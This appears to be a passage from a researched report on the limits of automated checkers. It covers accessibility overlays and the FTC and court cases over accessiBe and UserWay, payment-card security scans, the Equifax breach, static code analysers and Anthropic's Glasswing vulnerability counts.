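|---|---|---|
| Very effective | 3 | 9% |
| Somewhat effective | 7 | 21% |
| Not very effective | 8 | 24% |
| Not at all effective | 16 | 47% |

About seven in ten gave one of the two lower ratings. Of all 47 respondents, 20 (about 43%) had abandoned websites or visited them less because of overlays. Shinohara's summary of the paper, in UW CREATE's *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), gives roughly the same percentage for people who stopped using such sites altogether, but the 43% also counts people who only visited less, so the share who stopped completely may be lower. The most common reason was that the site was less accessible than before the overlay. Others mentioned slow or buggy pages and disruptive prompts.

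Interviewees described hearing the overlay's voice and their own screen reader's at the same time, and finding that shortcuts no longer worked as they should. Some had encountered overlays on the websites of utility companies, where customers can't simply shop elsewhere. One interviewee said of the economics, "We're not the customer. The disabled person is absolutely not the customer."

With 47 people, even a random sample could only narrow the true share who left or cut back to between roughly 30% and 57%. This sample wasn't random, because Makati and colleagues recruited through disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, which had publicly condemned accessiBe in 2021. Members may have had stronger views than other blind internet users, and the interviewees were unusually comfortable with technology. Recruiting this way did make it more likely that respondents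 actually used screen readers, which an open link on social media would not ensure.

A survey of people who have encountered overlays also misses some successes, because visitors may not notice when an overlay supplies a good label, and failures are easier to remember. Many respondents reported faults on sites with overlays, such as a wrong reading order (64%) or bad labels on form fields (62%), but the shops may have created some of those faults themselves. Respondents also reported clashes between the overlay's screen reader and their own (51%), which are better evidence against the product because they can't happen without it.

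Makati and colleagues also tested whether people visited sites less often after an overlay appeared, and found a significant drop (Z = 1.9, p = .028, r = .6). This result is shakier than it looks. A Z of 1.9 gives that p-value only in a one-sided test, which counts evidence of a fall and disregards the possibility of a rise. A two-sided test would give about .06, just over the conventional threshold of .05. The effect size also hints at small numbers. The usual formula is r = Z/√N, so

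N = (Z/r)² = (1.9/0.6)² ≈ 10.

This kind of test excludes people whose visits didn't change, which may be why so few remain. The ratings and the accounts of what went wrong are the stronger part of the study.

A web design agency's survey of a similar group had similar results. Houle, in *Study Reveals*, collected 42 responses through the American Council of the Blind's newsletter. Thirty people called overlays moderately or very harmful, 11 reported no impact or mixed effects, and one found them very helpful. The survey adds only a little to the earlier one, because Houle's agency sells accessible web design and advises readers to remove their overlays, and because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a newsletter survey.

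Kubesch's user study had participants use actual sites, so it doesn't depend on their memory. Kubesch reports that 36% of the 21 participants, all of whom had permanent visual impairments, never detected any of the overlays. One participant with low vision saw a button with a stick figure on it but had no idea what it was for. People who didn't notice an overlay gave the site the best usability ratings. Ratings were worse among those who detected one, worse still among those who interacted with it, and worst among those who switched features on.

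People who opened the overlay's panel may have rated the site lower because the overlay made it harder to use. But people who are struggling with a page are also more likely to look for help, and they would have rated the site lower anyway. Randomly assigning people to the site with or without the overlay would separate the two explanations.

The participants were less hostile than the American respondents. When asked how they wanted to browse in future, 11 preferred to rely on their own devices and settings, but six wanted an overlay as well, and one, who hadn't noticed any of the overlays in the study, wanted to use only an overlay. Kubesch suspects that volunteers are often polite about a proposed innovation and that people who meet barriers everywhere hope for anything that might remove them. That seems right, although some participants gave practical reasons. One could imagine using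 an overlay on a hotel's computer, where their own settings aren't available.

### The case against, and the vendors' answer

Many accessibility professionals consider it settled that overlays don't help disabled users. More than 800 have signed the Overlay Fact Sheet, a public statement on the harms of overlays, according to Fighting Talk's *Why I don't use accessibility overlays (and why you shouldn't either)*. The signatories include contributors to WCAG and to the specifications for HTML and ARIA. In a 2021 resolution, the National Federation of the Blind called vendors' claims misleading, unproven and unethical. Roselli quotes a survey of members of the International Association of Accessibility Professionals in which 90% had seen companies make false advertising claims about the technology. OZeWAI, an Australian accessibility group, cites a WebAIM survey in which 67% of practitioners,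 and 72% of respondents with disabilities, rated overlays ineffective.

Some of these critics earn their living from manual audits and repairs, which an effective overlay would make less necessary. That's a reason to give the tests more weight than the signatures. This concern applies much less to the blind organisations, whose members are the people the products are supposed to help. Illinois's state technology department (DoIT) takes a more moderate position in *Accessibility Overlays*, accepting that the products may eventually become effective but advising against putting them on state websites for now.

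Vendors and their defenders mainly answer that a partial repair is better than none, that some visitors like the display settings, and that the products have improved.

A partial repair seems better than none when the owner can't fix the site. Silktide's *Why Overlays Aren't the Accessibility Silver Bullet They Claim to Be* is critical of overlays, but grants that some organisations can't access their site's code and that others install an overlay in good faith while they wait for proper repairs. Roselli (2025), in *#ARTY Could Get You Sued*, recounts a long online exchange in which an executive of the company AAAnow argued that overlays are better than nothing but didn't disclose that AAAnow sells one. The lack of disclosure is a fair complaint, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

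The argument holds for only some pages. On a news article, each decent image description added helps a little, whatever else is wrong with the page. On a checkout page, the customer has to get through every step, so fixing most of the faults may make no difference. The faults that remained in Hartman and Gorichanaz's experiment included the severe ones, which are the most likely to stop someone. The argument also assumes that repairs do no harm, but Kubesch found two new failures, and some survey respondents found sites less accessible than before.

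An overlay's value also depends on what the site owner would have done without it. Two repaired criteria out of 26 are a gain if the owner would otherwise have done nothing. But if the owner would have hired a developer for a week, the overlay may have left disabled customers without a working checkout. *From Struggle to Success*, a 2026 paper on helping screen reader users with unfamiliar software, reviews earlier research and notes that overlays can create a false sense of compliance and hide barriers that persist. Neither it nor the other studies here estimate how often owners stop repairing their sites, so the size of this harm is unknown.

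The display settings deserve a better press than the automatic repairs. Contrast was so poor in one part of the festival site that some of Kubesch's participants couldn't read the text, and an overlay fixed it by putting a black background behind the words. Some of the people in Makati and colleagues' study also benefited from changes to font size or contrast. But Groves compared the panels with what people already have on their computers, and most settings came off badly:

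| Setting | In the overlay panels | In the browser or operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Line spacing | Four products offered it, and most did it well | Not built in, but browser add-ons do it |
| Letter spacing | Four products offered it, two as a separate control | Not built in, but browser add-ons do it |
| Dimming all but one area | Four products offered it, and Groves thought it arguably the most useful feature | Browser add-ons do it |
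| Text size | Only one product went beyond 200%, often with overlapping text | Built in, with larger sizes |
| High contrast | All products adjusted contrast in some way, with uneven results | Built in, with finer control |
| Stopping animations | All products claimed it, and three did it effectively | Built in |

Even when a panel's settings are useful, they apply to only one website. A person who needs larger text to buy a radio also needs it to read their email. One of Kubesch's participants pointed out that a system setting applies everywhere and doesn't need adjusting again on each new site. Groves tested the products about five years ago and some panels will have improved since, but an improved panel's settings still apply to only one site.

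Automated help might work better as a tool that disabled people choose for themselves. *From Struggle to Success* presents AskEase, an assistant that belongs to the screen reader user and gives step-by-step guidance without changing the application's interface. A person who chooses such a tool can also switch it off, and its maker has to please that person. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, argues that AI is better than ever at helping disabled people use the web, even as it makes the web itself less accessible.

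The clearest improvements in these products are in image description, and Hartman and Gorichanaz found the overlays most successful with alternative text and form fields. But they still found severe errors in their recent experiment, which included products marketed as AI-powered. Masoodi (2026), in *Can AI Fix Web Accessibility?*, attributes this to where the AI is used, arguing that it can help a great deal while someone is writing a page but can't fix accessibility in the visitor's browser. "Can't" may prove too strong as models get better at working out what a page's code does. Even then, a developer can review a suggested label or try out a repaired menu before publishing it, whereas an overlay's changes go straight to the visitor.

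Some vendors have lowered their claims. Roselli (2025), in *#Accesstive Will Get You Sued*, credits Accesstive with stating openly that its widget alone doesn't guarantee legal compliance. Nayyar's *Are Accessibility Overlays Compliant?*, a guide on the vendor WebAbility's website, answers "No" and recommends repairing the source code, while treating customisation features as potentially useful. This position is close to what the tests support. accessiBe has kept making a stronger claim. After the FTC acted against its advertising, the company asserted that the complaint "in no way attacks the capabilities" of its technology to make customers' sites comply (Roselli, 2025, *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*).

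## What have regulators and courts decided about overlay vendors' promises?

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought the best-documented official case against an overlay vendor, accessiBe. The Israeli company, founded in 2018, sells an overlay called accessWidget. Most customers bought the standard plan, which covered sites of under 1,000 pages and cost $49 a month or $490 a year. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe promised in a video that every business could meet the ADA and WCAG within 48 hours for the annual price. It said in other advertisements that the panel of display settings covered 30% of WCAG's requirements, that an AI process handled the other 70%, and that a new scan every 24 hours would repair anything the owner had added.

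### What the FTC alleged

The FTC based its case on manual tests of websites that used accessWidget, belonging to businesses from banks to restaurants. It alleges that pictures of filet mignon and bison filets had descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item", and that other images had only a file name or a string of digits. All of these would satisfy a checker's rule that images must have alternative text.

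Other alleged faults could stop a customer from finishing a task. Keyboard users got stuck in a search box, or couldn't move from one month to the next in a reservation form. Screen readers announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button and gave no sign that an item had been added to the cart. Some sites sent customers to another company's domain to pay or book, where the overlay didn't run, so the purchase could fail at the last step.

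The FTC also alleges that when accessiBe's own testers checked sites by hand, they found errors on nearly all of them. If that's true, the company had evidence that contradicted its advertisements.

Buyers looking for independent reviews of accessiBe may have read ones the company paid for. According to the FTC, accessiBe paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review in September 2020, approved the text before publication, and in some cases asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored". It also allegedly hired a marketing company to produce similar reviews and push criticism further down Google's search results.

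### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 April 2025 lets accessiBe keep selling its widget. The company may also keep claiming that the widget can make any site WCAG-compliant, but only if the claim isn't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. The order defines such evidence as tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. A clean scan would probably not be enough, because the complaint cites W3C and other experts who say that no automated tool alone can determine whether a site meets the standard.

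Before a customer pays, accessiBe must also disclose that the widget won't repair pages on other domains or subdomains unless it is installed there too. If any test results contradict a claim covered by the order, the company must keep them for five years after it last makes the claim. The order lasts 20 years.

accessiBe paid $1 million, which the commission may use for refunds. The company's home page at one point advertised 167,743 customers. Divided among that many, the money comes to about $6 each, or a little over 1% of a year's standard subscription. Accessible Web, a company that commented on the proposed order, asked for a larger payment, and UsableNet, another accessibility company, asked the commission to take account of the harm to disabled people. In its replies, the FTC (2025) told both that the order already gave comprehensive relief, and left it unchanged. The refunds are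 for businesses that bought the widget. Nothing in the order obliges accessiBe to repair a website or to compensate a shopper who couldn't use one.

accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it settled before the evidence was tested at trial, so the settlement isn't a court finding. The commission can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, which is a lower standard than proof.

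accessiBe disputes the FTC's allegations in *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*. It says that the FTC relied largely on outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and may have used flawed testing methods, and that outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. That may well be true, but websites change, and a fault that is gone by the second test may still have been there during the first. The reply doesn't address the allegation about the company's own testers.

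The company is only partly right to say that the complaint did not challenge ADA compliance. The formal charges concern only WCAG claims and reviews, but the complaint also alleges barriers that would make sites difficult or impossible for disabled people to use.

### The buyers' lawsuits

The dermatology practice that faced a class action after paying accessiBe $490 sued the vendor in June 2024. The *Class Action Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024) names the practice as Sherwin K. Parikh MD, P.C., and the case is called Parikh v. accessiBe. A second business, Dillon Music, joined the suit. According to Midpage's *Sherwin K. Parikh MD, P.C. v. Accessibe, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs then sought to add a third business, Safe Life Defense, and new allegations that drew on the FTC's case.

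All three businesses say they relied on a promise of compliance within 48 hours and legal help if anyone sued, and that disabled plaintiffs sued them anyway. According to the newsletter article *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), accessiBe told each business that the lawsuit was invalid, referred it to a lawyer at its own expense, and sent an audit report stating that its site complied, even though a disabled person had said they couldn't use the site.

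On 31 March 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court for the Southern District of New York dismissed most of the claims. He held that the three businesses had accepted accessiBe's terms of service when they signed up. Those terms disclaimed all warranties and capped the company's liability at the greater of $50 or six months' fees, which would be $245 for a standard customer.

The breach of contract claim survived because New York law doesn't let a company cap damages for its own gross negligence at a nominal amount. The judge found gross negligence plausible on the facts alleged, in particular that accessiBe's testers had found errors on nearly every site, which the FTC had also alleged. He took notice of the FTC settlement but gave it no weight.

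A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The newsletter therefore goes too far when it concludes that accessiBe knew it couldn't deliver what it promised, because the plaintiffs still have to prove that. Silktide's commentary on the ruling described the case as ongoing.

The florist BloomsyBox's case against UserWay has reached a similar stage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation* of 13 February 2026 sets out the florist's allegations. UserWay's website promised "full WCAG & ADA compliance from day one" and said customers could "avoid lawsuits with only a single line of code". After a customer sued it in December 2023, BloomsyBox asked for the promised legal support and learned that its monthly plan didn't include any. It bought an annual plan,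 and within hours UserWay sent a guide with general information about the ADA and a summary of the claims. Four days after the florist received notice of the suit, UserWay told it the support case was closed. BloomsyBox hired its own lawyer and later paid to settle.

The author of that document is a magistrate judge, who assists the district judge and can only recommend an outcome. LFLegal expected the district judge to accept the recommendation, but as of August 2026 had noted no further ruling. The two decisions let different claims go forward:

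| Claim | Parikh v. accessiBe (ruling) | BloomsyBox v. UserWay (recommendation) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | Dismiss, because the florist didn't clearly allege that a contract existed |
| State consumer law | Dismissed, because accessiBe sells to businesses | Proceeds |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed as a duplicate of the contract claim | Proceeds |
| Federal warranty law | Dismissed, with fewer than 100 named plaintiffs | Dismiss, for the same reason |

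Much of the difference comes from the terms of service. The New York plaintiffs were bound by those terms and could sue for breach. BloomsyBox argued that UserWay's terms were unenforceable. That argument weakened BloomsyBox's contract claim, but it also kept UserWay from using the terms to block the misrepresentation claim. Neither court has decided whether a widget can make a site compliant.

The magistrate judge also recommended dismissing BloomsyBox's request for an injunction, a court order that would have made UserWay warn its other subscribers. In the judge's view, the florist already believes the product doesn't work and is unlikely to buy it again, so it faces no future harm that an injunction could prevent. By this reasoning, a buyer who discovers that a product doesn't work can seek its money back but can't make the vendor warn anyone else.

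UserWay also argued that BloomsyBox had contradicted itself. When the blind customer sued, BloomsyBox told the New York court that its website met the relevant accessibility standards, and it now says the opposite in Delaware. The magistrate judge held that this didn't bar the claim, because the first case had settled and no court had accepted the earlier statement. Still, a buyer in this position has a reason to defend its website's accessibility when a customer sues and to dispute it when seeking money from the vendor.

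Some buyers who are sued bring the overlay vendor into the same case. After Sylinia Jackson sued the food company Urbani Truffles in New York, Urbani brought in accessiBe as a third party. The docket at PacerMonitor (2025) shows a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves, in February 2025.

### When disabled customers sue

In suits by disabled customers, the overlay usually comes up as part of the business's defence. In *Murphy v. Eyebobs* (2021), a blind customer sued an online seller of glasses that used accessiBe. The case settled, so the court never ruled on the overlay. ADP, a large payroll company, signed a settlement with an organisation for blind people stating that overlays alone do not achieve accessibility, though that wording binds only the parties. Plaintiffs have also begun to bring technical evidence. JD Supra describes a complaint with an attached consultant's report,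 which argues that a widget can't ensure equal access and creates problems of its own.

accessiBe has a ruling to cite in return. accessiBe's *A court’s landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget’s role in advancing accessibility* concerns Erkan v. David A. Hidalgo, MD, P.C., in which a federal court in the Eastern District of New York dismissed a suit against a medical practice. The practice had made several improvements to its website. As accessiBe quotes the decision, the judge relied on these "and the site's use of an accessibility widget" to conclude that the alleged problems were unlikely to return. The widget did count in the defendant's favour, as one measure among several. accessiBe later said that the court had recognised the product as "an effective tool", which is more than the quoted words support.

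The company also says that no customer has ever lost a court case because the widget failed to support the site's accessibility. Even if true, this isn't very informative. The law firm Fredrikson reports that scores of businesses using accessiBe have been sued, but any that paid to settle did not lose in court. The same is true of BloomsyBox, a UserWay customer.

A business can also win by showing that it did the accessibility work. In Jones v. Moscot, decided on 5 March 2026, a blind plaintiff alleged being unable to buy a pair of sunglasses because of missing alternative text, unannounced pop-ups and controls that needed a mouse. Moscot, the seller, had worked with the accessibility firm Level Access since 2023. It submitted a declaration from its director of e-commerce and the firm's audit report. Level Access had investigated each alleged barrier and found none that would stop a screen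 reader user from buying the sunglasses, though it found one minor fault, which Moscot fixed.

Jones submitted no evidence in reply, and Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed the case as moot, meaning no live dispute remained. Egan, a lawyer at Seyfarth, which advises businesses on such suits, notes that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Jones may file an amended complaint or sue in state court.

Moscot's best evidence addressed whether someone using a screen reader could complete the purchase, but it came from the defendant and a firm it paid. According to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around*, the judge also gave significant weight to the fact that the site had one of the highest accessibility scores among Level Access's clients. A recording of Jones failing to check out might have changed the result.

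According to the newsletter, the complaint lists WCAG failures that an automated crawl could detect, which is typical of plaintiffs who file many near-identical suits. A failed scan doesn't prove that anyone was shut out, so plaintiffs' lawyers can misuse a checker as easily as vendors can.

Settlements can also leave a website inaccessible. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice asked a court in California to reject a class settlement with the clothing retailer Fashion Nova. The department objects in *Alcazar v. Fashion Nova Inc* (2026) that the agreement doesn't ensure any concrete steps to make the site accessible. It adds that the class lawyers' website for administering the settlement was inaccessible to people with vision disabilities.

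### Do widgets attract lawsuits or prevent them?

UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counts 5,114 suits in 2025, with 3,195 in federal courts and 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. Its monthly figures for suits against companies that already used a widget add up to 1,416, or about 28% of the total. UsableNet concludes that widgets do not reduce legal risk, but it sells services that compete with them.

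Even the 28% is uncertain, because UsableNet doesn't say whether its widget figures include state cases. Its percentage for previously sued companies is a share of federal suits only. If the widget figures are also federal, the share is 44%. Blue Atlas Marketing's *After Fashion Nova* cites a different estimate by AudioEye, which itself sells overlays, that nearly 40% of the organisations sued in 2025 had an overlay installed. That estimate counts each organisation once, however many suits it faced.

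UsableNet also says that a growing number of lawsuits are filed against companies that use widgets. Its figures for 2025 are nearly flat, with 703 in the first half and 713 in the second, and it gives no 2024 figure for comparison.

The larger problem is that a share of lawsuits isn't a risk. To find out whether a site with a widget is more likely to draw a suit, one has to know how many comparable sites have widgets and how many don't. Suppose there are a million comparable websites, and that each of the 5,114 suits was against a different one. Then 1,416 of the sued sites had widgets and 3,698 didn't, and the rates depend entirely on how common widgets are:

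| Share of all sites with a widget | Suits per 1,000 sites with a widget | Suits per 1,000 sites without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 28% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 7.4 | 0.4 |

The same lawsuit count is consistent with widgets more than tripling the risk, making no difference, or cutting it by more than half. Assuming a different number of websites would change the rates but not the ratios.

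The ratio would be about 29 based on the 2022 chart, which showed overlays on at most 1.3% of sites. But that chart covers all kinds of websites, and 70% of the suits in 2025 were against online shops. Overlays are probably much more common among American online shops than on the web as a whole, because vendors aim their warnings about lawsuits at these businesses.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that widgets cause suits. A company that has just been sued has a good reason to install a widget, and 45% of federal suits in 2025 were against companies that had been sued before. Such a company may be more likely to be sued again because of its history or its unrepaired website, regardless of the widget. The bias could also run the other way if large retailers with their own developers avoid widgets but attract suits because they're well known. A fair test would match shops by size, trade,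 location and past lawsuits, record when each installed a widget, and follow them for a year or more.

If a vendor promises that one line of code will avoid lawsuits, 1,416 suits in a year against companies with widgets are enough to refute that promise, though the code may still work sometimes. The count is also weak evidence about disabled customers, because UsableNet itself notes that a fairly small group of law firms brings most of the cases, and those firms choose whom to sue.

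### Public websites and the European position

The United States still has no regulation that sets a technical standard for private businesses' websites. A Justice Department rule of April 2024 requires state and local governments' sites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. On 20 April 2026, days before the first deadline, the department postponed it by a year. Governments serving 50,000 people or more now have until April 2027, and smaller ones until April 2028.

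The National Federation of the Blind (2026) sued over the delay. Its complaint lists what blind people are waiting to do on these sites, including registering to vote, seeing a doctor by video and enrolling for unemployment benefits. An agency that installs an overlay still has to meet the standard, and overlays left common failures in place in the tests of state websites described earlier.

The European Union has accessibility rules for public bodies and, since June 2025, for many private services, including online shops. The European Commission doesn't prohibit overlays, but in its guidance it calls claims of full compliance without manual work unrealistic, because no automated tool can cover every WCAG criterion at levels A and AA. An online shop may therefore offer a panel of display settings, but it remains responsible for whatever the overlay doesn't fix.

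## Does a clean security scan mean that customers' data is safe?

A blind shopper knows immediately when they can't check out, but a shopper whose card number is stolen may not find out for months, if ever, and often can't tell which shop lost it. Complaints therefore rarely reveal that a clean security scan was wrong, so shops, banks and customers depend on security scanners even more than on accessibility checkers.

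### How the scanners work

An external scan runs over the internet from the scanning company's computers. The scanner tries to connect to the server's ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections, and records which ones respond. Many servers reply with the name and version of their software, which the scanner looks up in a list of versions with known flaws. It also checks the site's security certificate and encryption settings. Then it follows the site's links, sends test values to its forms, and checks the replies for signs of weaknesses.

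An external security scan can't determine whether a shop stores card numbers unencrypted or whether a former employee's password still works. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) examined the 340 questions in the longest PCI DSS questionnaire for merchants. Of these, 271 concern company policies and features of the software that no outsider can verify automatically. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69, or about 9% of the whole questionnaire. Merchants with fewer than a million card transactions a year generally don't need an on-site audit, so usually no one else checks most of their answers.

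A source-code analyser examines a program's code without running it, and many analysers trace where data can flow. Suppose a shop's program puts whatever a visitor types in the search box straight into a database command. In an attack called SQL injection, someone could type part of a command and make the database return other customers' records. The analyser treats the search box as an untrusted source and the database command as a dangerous destination, and warns if data can get from one to the other without being cleaned. *QASecClaw* (2026) explains that most analysers err on the side of warning, so they may flag the search box even when the program already cleans the text.

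An analyser that reads only the code can't detect that the owner left the database on its default password. It also has no information about the rules of the business. If customers can open someone else's order by changing the order number in the web address, each line of code may still look sound on its own. Programmers call this a logic bug. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

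An inventory scanner identifies the ready-made components in a system and checks their versions against public lists of vulnerabilities. This works well for a known flaw in a component it has identified correctly. But it can't reveal an unpublished flaw, a mistake in the shop's own code, or a problem in a component missing from the inventory.

### A shop with planted flaws

In 2019 Rahaman and colleagues tested payment card security scans by posing as a customer. They built an online shop on OpenCart, a popular open-source shop software, and planted 35 vulnerabilities in it. An external scanner could in principle detect 29 of them. The other six involved storage, such as keeping card numbers and passwords in plain text, and the researchers included them to show what external scans can't detect. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's rules, the shop had to fix 26 of the 29 before a scanner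 could certify it.

The researchers then used six scanning services, priced from about $250 to $2,995 a year. They fixed only what each service required and repeated the scan until the shop passed. They kept the services anonymous because some vendors forbid customers to publish test results.

| Service | Price | Approved by the Council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
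| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanning services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Services 1 and 4 had the same results because Service 4 runs its scans on Service 1's system, so a merchant could pay $495 or $2,995 for the same detection. The study therefore tested only five scanning systems.

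The scanners had detected many of the remaining flaws. Every service detected that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which the Council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only Services 2 and 5 required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues found that five of the six services broke the guidelines by certifying the shop despite reporting flaws of this kind.

Even the best service passed a shop with SQL injection flaws in both its customer login and its administrator login. The shop also sent login details over an unencrypted connection. None of the six services detected any of these problems, although they had sent the site between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers then ran four general-purpose web scanners on the seven flaws that every service had missed, and the scanners found only two.

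The best service also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist. The shop's currency menu copied the scanner's test values back into the page, and the scanner treated the changed page as evidence of a flaw. The researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get certified, which didn't make customers any safer.

Next they examined 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using a lighter tool with 17 tests that wouldn't disturb a working shop. They found at least one flaw on 1,135 sites (94%) and at least one that should have made the site fail a scan on 1,031 (86%). They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it. Some banks may not have read the merchants' reports closely.

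The 86% also includes sites with flaws that are fairly hard to exploit. The most common of these, on 760 sites, was a missing check that scripts loaded from elsewhere haven't been changed. To exploit it, an attacker would first have to tamper with such a script. The researchers rated other flaws as high severity, meaning that anyone could exploit them immediately and do a lot of damage. The most common of those, on 169 sites, was sending sensitive information unencrypted. The counts for all the high-severity flaws add up to 334, but some sites may have had several, so between 14% and 28% of the sites had at least one. That is much lower than 86%, but it is still a lot of shops that take customers' cards.

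The study counted flaws and didn't measure how often card data was stolen. Rahaman and colleagues cite the retailer Target, which lost data on 40 million cards in 2013 while it had PCI DSS-compliant status. One breach doesn't show how often compliant companies lose data, but it does show that compliance doesn't guarantee the data is safe.

These results predate PCI DSS 4.0, which came out in 2022 and whose last new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025. Merchants now have to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and make sure nobody has altered them, which addresses the most common serious flaw on the live sites. The Council later dropped that requirement from the questionnaire for merchants that outsource their payments completely. Internal scans now have to log in to the systems they test, so they can examine settings that are invisible from outside. Merchants must also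 keep an inventory of third-party components in their own software. The quarterly external scan remains, and it still can't examine the shop's database.

### The component that Equifax's scan missed

Equifax is a US credit bureau, so it holds records on millions of people who never chose to do business with it. *Data Protection* (2018), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, found that attackers got into Equifax's systems through the website where consumers dispute errors in their records. The site used Apache Struts, free software for building web applications.

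A serious flaw in Struts became public on 7 March 2017. Two days later, Equifax's security team told staff by email to install the patch, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The person responsible for the dispute website never got the message because the mailing list was out of date, as eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach* explains. Packet Storm's *US government releases post-mortem report on Equifax hack* reports that unknown attackers scanned Equifax's servers on 10 March and found the vulnerable website, and that Equifax's own scan, about a week after the public alert, missed it. Attackers returned on 13 May and went unnoticed for about 76 days. They obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people, according to GAO.

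The attackers had found the flaw by scanning, so a scan from outside could detect it. Equifax's scan missed it, and SecureWorld reports that everyone then assumed there was no problem. The clean result may have been worse than no result, because without it someone might have kept asking which systems used Struts.

Besides the failed scan, GAO lists weaknesses in detecting attacks, separating databases from each other, and controlling access to data. An expired certificate had stopped Equifax from inspecting some of its network traffic, which helped the thieves stay hidden. A vulnerability scan checks for weaknesses that could let an attacker in, so even a perfect one in June might not have revealed that someone was already inside.

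### How many flaws do code analysers detect?

In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 320 published vulnerabilities from real programs written in Rust, a language whose compiler already prevents many memory errors. They ran six analysers on the vulnerable versions of these programs, and the best one found 19 of the 320 vulnerabilities, or 6%.

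They also reviewed the analysers' warnings on 25 popular projects. Of 1,401 warnings, 1,091 (78%) were false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 15% for Prusti, which gave only 20 warnings, to 88.5% for Rudra, the analyser that had found the most known vulnerabilities.

The low detection rate is partly due to the analysers' narrow scope. The 320 vulnerabilities belong to 84 types, and each analyser covers only 7 to 18 types. Finding 310 real problems in 25 projects is still useful, but a manager who receives a report with no warnings may not know which types of vulnerability it left out.

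Results for other languages agree more about missed flaws than about false alarms. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) tested analysers on artificial Java code and found that they detected only a tiny range of vulnerabilities but that their warnings were mostly right. *Memoir* (2026) reports that studies of real projects often find that more than half of the warnings are false. Analysers probably look more accurate on artificial code, because it contains fewer of the odd but harmless patterns that set off false alarms.

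The detection rate determines how reassuring a clean report should be. Suppose that half of all programs contain a serious flaw, that an analyser detects a share d of those flaws, and that it never raises a false alarm on a sound program. Then

P(flaw, given a clean report) = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d).

If a checker finds 6% of flaws, as the best Rust analyser did, a clean report lowers the chance that a program has a flaw from 50% to about 48%. If it found 72%, the share of detectable flaws that the best payment card service found, the chance would fall to 22%. Neither rate would carry over exactly to another program, but a clean report from a weak checker is little evidence that a program has no flaw.

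False alarms can also make a clean report less reliable. Developers who get many of them stop trusting the tool, and they can add instructions that make it ignore particular warnings. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) cites a finding that 50.8% of these instructions no longer suppress any warnings because the code has changed, but could hide a real vulnerability later.

Researchers often don't measure what their tools miss. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 analysers, found 182 papers in which researchers showed that a tool could detect vulnerabilities simply by counting the ones it found. Only 39 papers measured recall, the share of actual vulnerabilities found, and only nine measured the false-positive rate.

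### Found, reported and fixed

A high count of findings doesn't show that customers are safer either. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its models so that they can look for vulnerabilities. The company also uses the models itself to search open-source software, and it publishes its progress on that part of the work. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

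| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the project's public ledger of individual findings and counted far fewer fixes. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted 217 findings marked as fixed and called the result "a staggering failure". Another 4,866 were with the maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

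Both counts of fixes are correct. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that 217 counts ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 counts reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. By the first count about 4% of the reported flaws have a fix, and by the second about 12%. VulnCheck stresses that only 15 more entries gained the "fixed" status between early September and November, but over the same period the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 (reported in September by Garrity, 2026, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its harsh tone. But even by the higher count, most of the reported flaws have no patch.

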